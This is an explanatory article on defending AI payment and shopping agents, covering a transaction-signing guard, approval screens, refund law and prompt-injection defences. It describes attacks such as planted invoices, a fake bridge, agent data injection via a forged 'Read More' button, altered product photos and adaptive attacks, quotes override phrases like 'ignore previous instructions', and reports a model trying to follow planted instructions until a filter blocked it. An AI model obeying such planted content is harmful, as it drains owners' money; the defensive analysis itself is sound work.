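A cryptocurrency transaction can do more than pay somebody. For example, it can transfer ownership of an account or give a program permission to withdraw money later. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a guard that holds the wallet's signing key and checks these effects.

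1. The guard runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records the changes to balances, permissions and ownership.
2. A solver, a program that searches for cases that break a set of rules, looks for any price within 0.5 percent of the current one at which the transaction would violate the owner's policy.
3. The guard turns the simulated result into conditions, such as the smallest amount that the payee must receive.
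4. The wallet carries out the transaction and checks these conditions in a single atomic step. If any condition fails, the whole transaction is cancelled.

The last step matters because an attacker can change something between the simulation and the real payment. In ten test scenarios, the agent tried to pay an invoice in a token whose issuer could charge a transfer fee. The attacker set the fee to zero during the simulation, then raised it to between 30 and 90 percent before the real payment. The guard cancelled all ten payments because the payee would have received too little.

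Ghosh compared the guard with simpler defences in 260 scripted scenarios.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 100 of 140 | 100 of 120 |
| Simulation and policy check, without step 4 | 81 of 140 | 117 of 120 |
| Full guard | 131 of 140 | 117 of 120 |

In all nine attacks that got past the full guard, the agent made 20 to 30 currency trades on a dishonest exchange. Each trade lost about 1.8 percent, which the policy allowed as a normal trading cost. A budget of $5,000 per session kept the total loss in each scenario below $4,800.

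These percentages come from attacks that Ghosh designed together with the defence, so, as Ghosh acknowledges, they don't estimate how well it would work elsewhere. An independent audit of the first draft found that the guard had counted the amount the agent intended to pay as the amount the payee received. The ten fee attacks test the fix for this error.

#### Twenty episodes with real agents

Ghosh also let models operate the wallet in 20 episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted the same ten tasks, six of which contained planted content. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange. Both also proposed a deposit into a fake bridge that they had found in some documentation. (A bridge is a service that moves money from one blockchain to another.)

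The guard and the allowlist refused the deposit. In five scripted versions of this attack, a Claude model that reviewed each transaction allowed every deposit, with or without the simulation results. It could not detect the fraud because a deposit into the fake bridge looked exactly like one into a real bridge.

The guard didn't detect the fraud either. A real bridge also takes money without immediately returning any, and the guard would refuse it for the same reason. An owner who wants to use a bridge has to approve it in advance and is then safe only if they approve the right one.

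The episodes provide little evidence of how the guard would handle other attacks. Haiku reported trying to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked those attempts before they reached the guard. Ghosh had also told the models they were in a test environment, which may have made them more careful.

A reviewing model can still help. Without the simulation results, it flagged all five currency trades that lacked a minimum price, before anyone exploited them. But the results could mislead it. When an attacker planned to replace an exchange's program after the check, the model approved two of five trades without the simulation results and all five with them, because the simulation showed nothing wrong.

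The guard's checks typically add 41,000 units of gas, the fee unit on Ethereum. At Ghosh's example prices, that costs between $0.10 and $3.08 per transaction. This may be reasonable for a large payment, but it isn't for data that costs half a cent, unless the agent uses a cheaper network.

### Asking a person

An owner can require approval for every payment above a threshold, such as $50. The approver can judge a payment only if the screen shows the item, the payee, the final price or exact maximum, and the owner's original request. Also showing the price of the cheapest suitable alternative would reveal many manipulated choices. In the camera example, the screen should have shown the requested $50 next to the proposed $80.

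Software outside the model should fill in this screen from the cart and the original request, because a summary written by the agent may repeat the seller's claims. In the tests with altered product photographs, agents often described expensive products as good value. Aviv and colleagues list a mismatch between the displayed summary and the signed fields as a separate threat, so the software should also sign exactly what it displayed.

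The record of the approval must not come from the agent. In another of their demonstrations, a fraudster with a stolen card runs a shopping agent that reports a low risk score and claims that an extra identity check has already happened. The payment processor accepts the claim and skips the check. In AP2's reference software, the agent can write this information, and nobody verifies where it came from.

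#### Repeated requests

Louck and colleagues concede that their confirmation rule works only if users read each request before approving it. If one in 50 requests involved a manipulated purchase, users would see 49 harmless requests for every harmful one and might well stop reading them. An attacker could encourage this by triggering several harmless requests first. Neither Louck and colleagues nor Aviv and colleagues tested how real users respond, so the protection that a confirmation screen adds is unknown.

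Raising the threshold reduces the number of approval requests but lets more payments through unseen. With a threshold of $20, an agent could pay a $3 fee 33 times and spend $99 without asking anyone. The gate can prevent this by adding up all payments since the last approval. With the same $20 threshold, it would require approval before the seventh payment of $3. It should count all payees together, since one seller can use several names.

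Ghosh's policy has a similar gap. It lets each transaction lose up to $25 plus 3 percent of the money spent, so that the guard doesn't refuse transactions because of ordinary trading costs. It requires ordinary accounts to be approved as payees, but not programs on the blockchain. The guard would therefore accept a $25 payment to a program that gave nothing in return, and the session budget would allow about 200 such payments.

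### Refunds and who bears the loss

If a bad payment goes through, the owner's chance of recovering the money depends on how the agent paid. Nobody can reverse a settled x402 payment, so a refund depends on the seller, who may be the attacker. A cardholder can dispute a charge, but card payment rules mainly distinguish payments the customer authorised from those they didn't. A purchase by a deceived agent doesn't fit neatly into either group.

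In the United States, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, generally does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it. Both rules predate agents that can shop, and it is unclear how they apply when an owner gives an agent a card and a seller then deceives the agent. A bank could plausibly argue that the owner had authorised the payment.

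The duplicated $48 charge is a simpler case because Regulation Z lets cardholders dispute billing errors, such as accounting mistakes and charges for goods they didn't accept, within 60 days of the statement. It would be harder to recover money from a seller who falsely claimed the $60 pair was no longer available, because the owner received the $95 pair the agent had ordered.

Small purchases can have less protection. In Britain, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company jointly liable when a seller misrepresents a product, but only if the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A false $3 licence fee is far too small to qualify.

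The signed records in AP2 can help either side in a dispute. The camera buyer's signature on an $80 mandate would support the merchant. A saved copy of the shoe listing, like the one A-VIP makes, would support the owner by showing that the shop advertised $40 before charging $48. Five of the 48 threats that Aviv and colleagues describe concern gaps in this evidence, such as records that a company deletes before the dispute begins.

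The payment gate should count a refund only when the money has arrived. Suppose the agent has a hard limit of $100. It has paid $96 for the shoes, and the shop promises to return $48. If the gate counts the promised refund, it calculates that the agent has spent $48 and approves another payment of $50. If the refund never comes, the agent has spent $146.

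## Filtering and separating what the agent reads

Payment checks happen after the agent has read the reviews and made its choice. Software can also act earlier, by removing or isolating text before the model processes it. This could stop the agent from paying the fake documentation site's $3 licence fee, which is too small for most hard limits to block. But most filters look for instructions, so they can miss the many budget attacks that contain none.

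### How the main methods work

#### Removing what a person can't see

Many planted instructions are invisible to a person viewing the page. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) lists the usual methods: shrinking the text to a single pixel, making it almost transparent, marking it as hidden, or placing it in code comments and metadata. To remove such text, filtering software lays out the page as a browser would, calculates each element's size, colour and position, and passes only what a person could see to the agent.

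Filtering out text that people can't see would remove the hidden instruction to send $5,000 that Forcepoint found. On the fake documentation site that Zscaler described, it would remove the off-screen text and the metadata, but not the fee, which the site also shows to people. It would also miss planted reviews, because they are visible. And it would remove some honest information, since shops often put prices in the metadata for search engines.

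Detection also depends on which version of the page the software checks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) therefore compares detectors on several views of the same page and counts the attacks they catch in every view, in only some, or in none.

#### Marking untrusted text

The software can use spotlighting on outside text, either by wrapping it in delimiters or by changing it in a regular way, such as replacing every space with a symbol.

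Marking may make the model less likely to follow an order to pay, but it doesn't detect or remove anything. It can't help against a false price, because the model is supposed to treat a price as data.

#### Classifying passages

A classifier scores each passage on how likely it is to contain a planted instruction. If the score is above a threshold, the software deletes the passage, blocks the page or asks the owner. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

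The simplest classifiers search for fixed phrases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that "ignore previous instructions" and "if you are an LLM" were among the common triggers on real pages. Other classifiers use a second language model to judge the text.

A classifier has a good chance of catching text that bluntly orders the agent to pay. A request for a plausible licence fee is harder to catch, because honest software companies also tell visitors to buy a licence. A flattering description contains almost nothing for a classifier to detect.

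#### Replaying a step without the owner's task

Another method tests what caused an action. MELON, a defence that researchers published in 2025, works roughly like this:

1. The agent reads a page and proposes an action, such as a payment of $5,000.
2. The software runs the step again with the same page, but with a neutral task in place of the owner's.
3. If the agent proposes the same payment again, the page must have caused it, and the software blocks it.

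This defence can catch an order that has nothing to do with the owner's task. It will usually miss a false claim that the $60 shoes have sold out, because that claim only changes which shoes the agent buys. Without the shopping task, the agent buys no shoes, so there is no matching action. The defence could miss the licence fee for the same reason, if the agent pays it only because it is trying to fix an installation error.

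#### Passing on only typed fields

The strictest method keeps the page's text away from the model that makes the decision. A separate reader, which can be an ordinary program or a language model without tools, fills in a fixed form. The price must be a number, the seller an identifier from a known list, and availability yes or no. The software rejects anything else, and the deciding model receives only the completed form.

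This form has no field that can hold an order to pay, but any field can still contain false information. A seller can move the agent from the $60 pair to the $95 pair with a false "no" under availability, and false reviews can raise an average rating. The form also leaves out details that matter to a buyer, such as how well the shoes grip a wet court. Adding a free-text field for them would again let a seller insert an order to pay.

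### False data in trusted places

Some attackers can forge data that they should not be able to write. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies tool outputs that mix text written by strangers, such as the body of a review, with data from the platform, such as the reviewer's name. Only punctuation, tags or line breaks separate the two.

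In agent data injection, the attacker's text imitates those separators, so the model mistakes part of the review for a separate record that the platform supplied. Ordinary software reads the data correctly because it accepts only exact separators, but a language model often accepts an approximate imitation, even when the tool has marked the characters as plain text.

In one demonstration, the user asked only for a summary of product reviews. The agent's software numbers every button on the page, and the model clicks a button by giving its number. A planted review contained a fake "Read More" button labelled with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent tried to read more of the review, it bought the product.

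Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser were vulnerable to the attack. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click without specifying which button. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas because the browser gives buttons random identifiers that the attacker can't predict.

Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time against agents with leading defences. Agent data injection succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. Choi and colleagues explain why several common defences miss it:

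- Classifiers look for instructions, and the forged text resembles ordinary tool output.
- Checks that compare an action with the user's request find no conflict, because the agent is still doing the requested task.
- A fixed plan stays intact, but the agent carries it out with false data.

In their assessment, tracking the origin of each value can stop the attack, and so can restricting what the agent may do, if someone writes detailed enough rules. Random identifiers help only with some data formats. Removing the separator characters also works but makes the agent much worse at its job.

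Choi and colleagues add that forged records could give a shopping agent false price comparisons. But a seller can lie in its own listing without forging anything. The seller is supposed to fill in the price, description and stock notice, so software that tracks where these fields came from would correctly identify the seller as their source and let them through.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue more broadly, in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, that separating data from instructions misses attacks that manipulate the context, and also makes agents behave less appropriately when nobody is attacking. A shopping agent that ignored every instruction on a page, for instance, could fail to learn the total at an honest checkout, because the page may tell the buyer to enter a postcode before it quotes shipping.

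### Attack success and task success together

*AgentSecBench* reports a task score alongside attack success, because a filter can also delete text that the agent needs. The score is the share of expected words that appear in the answers to clean tasks, so it is only a rough substitute for task success. One test plants an instruction in a document, another plants a secret that the user may not see, and the third plants a request to use a forbidden tool. The paper tested only two very small models, the Qwen3 versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

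| Defence | Attack success | Task score on clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 36.1% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Removing records the user may not see | 33.3% | 36.1% |
| Removing the names of forbidden tools | 6.2% | 36.1% |
| Pattern filter | 4.2% | 36.1% |
| All combined | 0% | 33.5% |

The request for a forbidden tool is the closest of these tests to an unwanted payment. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs without a defence, in 11 with markers, and in none with the pattern filter. Markers helped a little on this test, but they look worse than no defence overall because the number of runs that leaked the secret rose from 3 to 9 out of 16 with markers.

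These figures probably overstate how well the pattern filter works, because it searches for override phrases and the names of forbidden tools, which are exactly what the simulated attacks contain. Each test also used only eight cases per model.

#### A contract that the agent can't change

A larger comparison comes from *APEX*, a defence unrelated to the payment system of the same name. It works more like a payment gate than a filter. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the software turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each detail of an action may come from. For the shoe purchase, the contract might permit one payment, to the shop whose pair the agent selected, for the price in that shop's listing. The software would refuse a "clearance fee" to another account because it would not match the contract.

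The software also plants probes by replacing a piece of outside text, such as an account number that the task doesn't need, with a unique code. If that code appears in a payment request, the agent has used information it had no reason to use. After a refusal, the software tries to repair the action or hands the rest of the task to a fresh agent.

The researchers compared this defence with others on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. AgentDojo plants instructions in the output of a fixed set of tools, while ASB-OPI also gives the agent tools that serve the attacker. The table shows the share of user tasks completed without an attack ("clean") and with one ("attacked").

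| Defence | AgentDojo: clean / attacked | AgentDojo: attack success | ASB-OPI: clean / attacked | ASB-OPI: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.66% / 73.77% | 17.01% | 88.24% / 71.23% | 59.80% |
| Spotlighting | 94.85% / 86.96% | 0.16% | 92.16% / 62.06% | 51.13% |
| Tool Filter (picks the tools in advance) | 21.65% / 22.42% | 0.16% | 47.06% / 50.88% | 15.29% |
| MELON | 51.55% / 38.95% | 0.64% | 84.31% / 80.39% | 13.48% |
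| CaMeL (tracks where values come from) | 76.29% / 74.88% | 1.11% | 88.24% / 72.11% | 13.77% |
| APEX | 86.60% / 80.29% | 0% | 90.20% / 85.05% | 0% |

Spotlighting and Tool Filter had the same attack success rate on AgentDojo, but Tool Filter completed less than a quarter of the clean tasks. Spotlighting seems the better choice unless the attacker also supplies a tool, in which case it stops few attacks. An owner who looked at only one benchmark, or only at attack success, could pick the wrong defence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) warns that results for defences at different layers are not directly comparable. This table uses the same model and tasks throughout, which avoids only part of that problem.

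The contract did most of the work on ASB-OPI. Without it, attack success rose to 57.6 percent, nearly as high as with no defence, while removing the probes changed nothing. (The probes did matter on two other benchmarks.)

The contract can't stop harm that results from permitted actions and permitted information. In the researchers' example, the task authorises a reply to an email, but the attacker controls what the reply says. The same problem arises when an agent is told to buy the cheapest pair in stock. The agent has to rely on the shops' stock notices, so a false notice that the $60 pair has sold out can affect its choice without breaking the contract. A contract written in advance also can't fully cover a task that leaves the decision to outside text, such as "pay whatever this invoice says".

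### Defences against altered photographs

A text filter can't detect PriceBlind, the attack that alters a product photograph so that an agent overlooks a high price. Qian and Kang tried six image and price defences on Mobile-Agent-v2.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy with clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| Image compression | 72% | 94% |
| Slight blur | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
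| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Price verification | 12% | 88% |
| Price verification with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Robust-CLIP and AdPO train a model to resist small changes to a picture. They only partly protect against PriceBlind. Qian and Kang suspect this is because PriceBlind makes an expensive product resemble ordinary cheap goods, while the training mainly prepares a model for arbitrary distortions. Price verification uses a separate step to read the price and check it against the user's request before the agent can click, so it doesn't depend on how the picture looks.

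With both defences, the agent made nine more mistakes in every 100 clean tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the attack is. If every failed attack led to the correct purchase, the combined defence would produce more correct purchases only when altered photographs affected more than about 11 percent of tasks. But counting correct purchases may be the wrong measure, because the attack makes the agent choose an item that costs at least $200 instead of one that costs at most $50, while a mistake in a clean task could be a harmless refusal. The study doesn't separate refusals from wrong purchases.

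Qian and Kang also warn that attackers could shift to attacking the software that reads the price. Reading the price from the page's underlying text, where available, would avoid that problem.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, but a persistent attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. The adaptive part of BrowseSafe++ automates this. One model reviews each failed attempt, another revises the planted text, and the test restarts from the same point.

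In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 published defences with several such methods, including having people search for attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of them. Some of the 12 protect chatbots from harmful requests rather than agents from planted text.

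Later tests found that adapting attacks to the defence had a smaller but still large effect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack against each defence on a small Qwen3 model. The average attack success rate rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. MELON and two other defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

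The researchers behind APEX ran adaptive attacks as well, on those ASB-OPI cases where the method applied.

| Defence | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive | User tasks completed under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.00% | 86.25% | 97.00% |
| MELON | 12.50% | 29.50% | 99.75% |
| CaMeL | 10.75% | 26.25% | 98.75% |
| APEX | 0% | 0% | 96.00% |

Without a defence, the agent finished almost every task but usually also did what the attacker wanted. The zeros for APEX are encouraging, but they come from the team that built it. The adaptive attack tried to trigger malicious tool calls, which a contract is well suited to refuse, but did not try to win a sale by lying about a permitted product.

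Models have become harder to deceive, though none is immune. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 attempts, and 66 percent when the attacker could use the study's full allowance. Giving the attacker a record of strategies that had worked before, and updating it along the way, made the attacks more effective.

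A real seller would have a similar record. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), by contrast, gives the attacker at most ten rounds against each defence and makes it start again on every page. But the attacker sees the defence's explanations or the agent's responses, which a seller usually would not. It is therefore hard to say whether real attackers are stronger or weaker than such tests suggest.

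One filter that has done well in testing is *PromptArmor* (2025), which uses a language model to check incoming text. On AgentDojo, it kept missed attacks, false alarms and attack success low against a program that revised its attacks after feedback. However, its developers ran this test themselves with one search method, and Nasr and colleagues argue that weak search methods make defences look safer than they are. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also questions whether a slightly better detector is much harder to evade. It suggests that signals an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from, will help more.

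Checks in ordinary software have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to protect secrets against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked each answer before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That check was relatively easy because the developers knew which secrets to look for. A payment gate can likewise enforce a spending cap and a list of approved payees, but it has no list of bad purchases to check against.

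### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 page in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95 percent of malicious pages but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Over 100,000 pages:

- 100 pages are malicious. The filter catches 95 and misses 5.
- 99,900 pages are harmless. The filter flags 999 of them.

That makes 999 / 95, or about 10.5, false alarms for each true one. In general, if *p* is the share of malicious pages, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless pages that it flags, the number of false alarms per true alarm is:

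*f* × (1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*)

If only 1 page in 10,000 were malicious, the same filter would raise about 105 false alarms for each true one. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of malicious pages among those that shopping agents visit. Catching more attacks would hardly reduce the number of false alarms per true one. If 1 page in 1,000 were malicious, the filter would still raise about ten false alarms for each true one even if it caught every attack. To reduce that to one false alarm, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless pages.

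These errors add up over a purchase. If an agent opens 20 harmless pages and the errors are independent, the filter has an 18 percent chance of flagging at least one. If the software deletes flagged text, losing one suspicious sentence from a review does little damage, but losing a real shipping charge makes the agent compare the wrong totals. If the software instead asks the owner about each flag, more than nine in ten questions will be about harmless pages, and the owner may stop reading the questions.

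### What a filter adds to a hard limit

A filter is most useful against losses that a hard limit allows. Suppose the shoe agent has a monthly cap of $100 and would pay each of 33 demands for a false $3 fee. Without a filter, the owner loses $99 and the cap never blocks a payment. If a filter catches 95 percent of the demands, the expected loss falls to about $5, leaving most of the budget for what the owner wanted to buy.

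The filter doesn't lower the owner's maximum loss. Even if its misses were independent, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one of the 33 demands got through. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because one operator can put the same text on many sites. If that text gets past the filter once, it will probably get past all 33 times, and the owner will lose the full $99. The 95 percent catch rate was measured on test attacks, and an attacker can choose different ones. The cap keeps the loss below $100 either way, because it limits spending regardless of the wording.

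Filters also add to the cost of running the agent. MELON runs the model again to check a step, and a filter that uses a language model has to process every page, including any padding an attacker adds to raise the bill. The owner should therefore count the filter's charges towards the session's budget.
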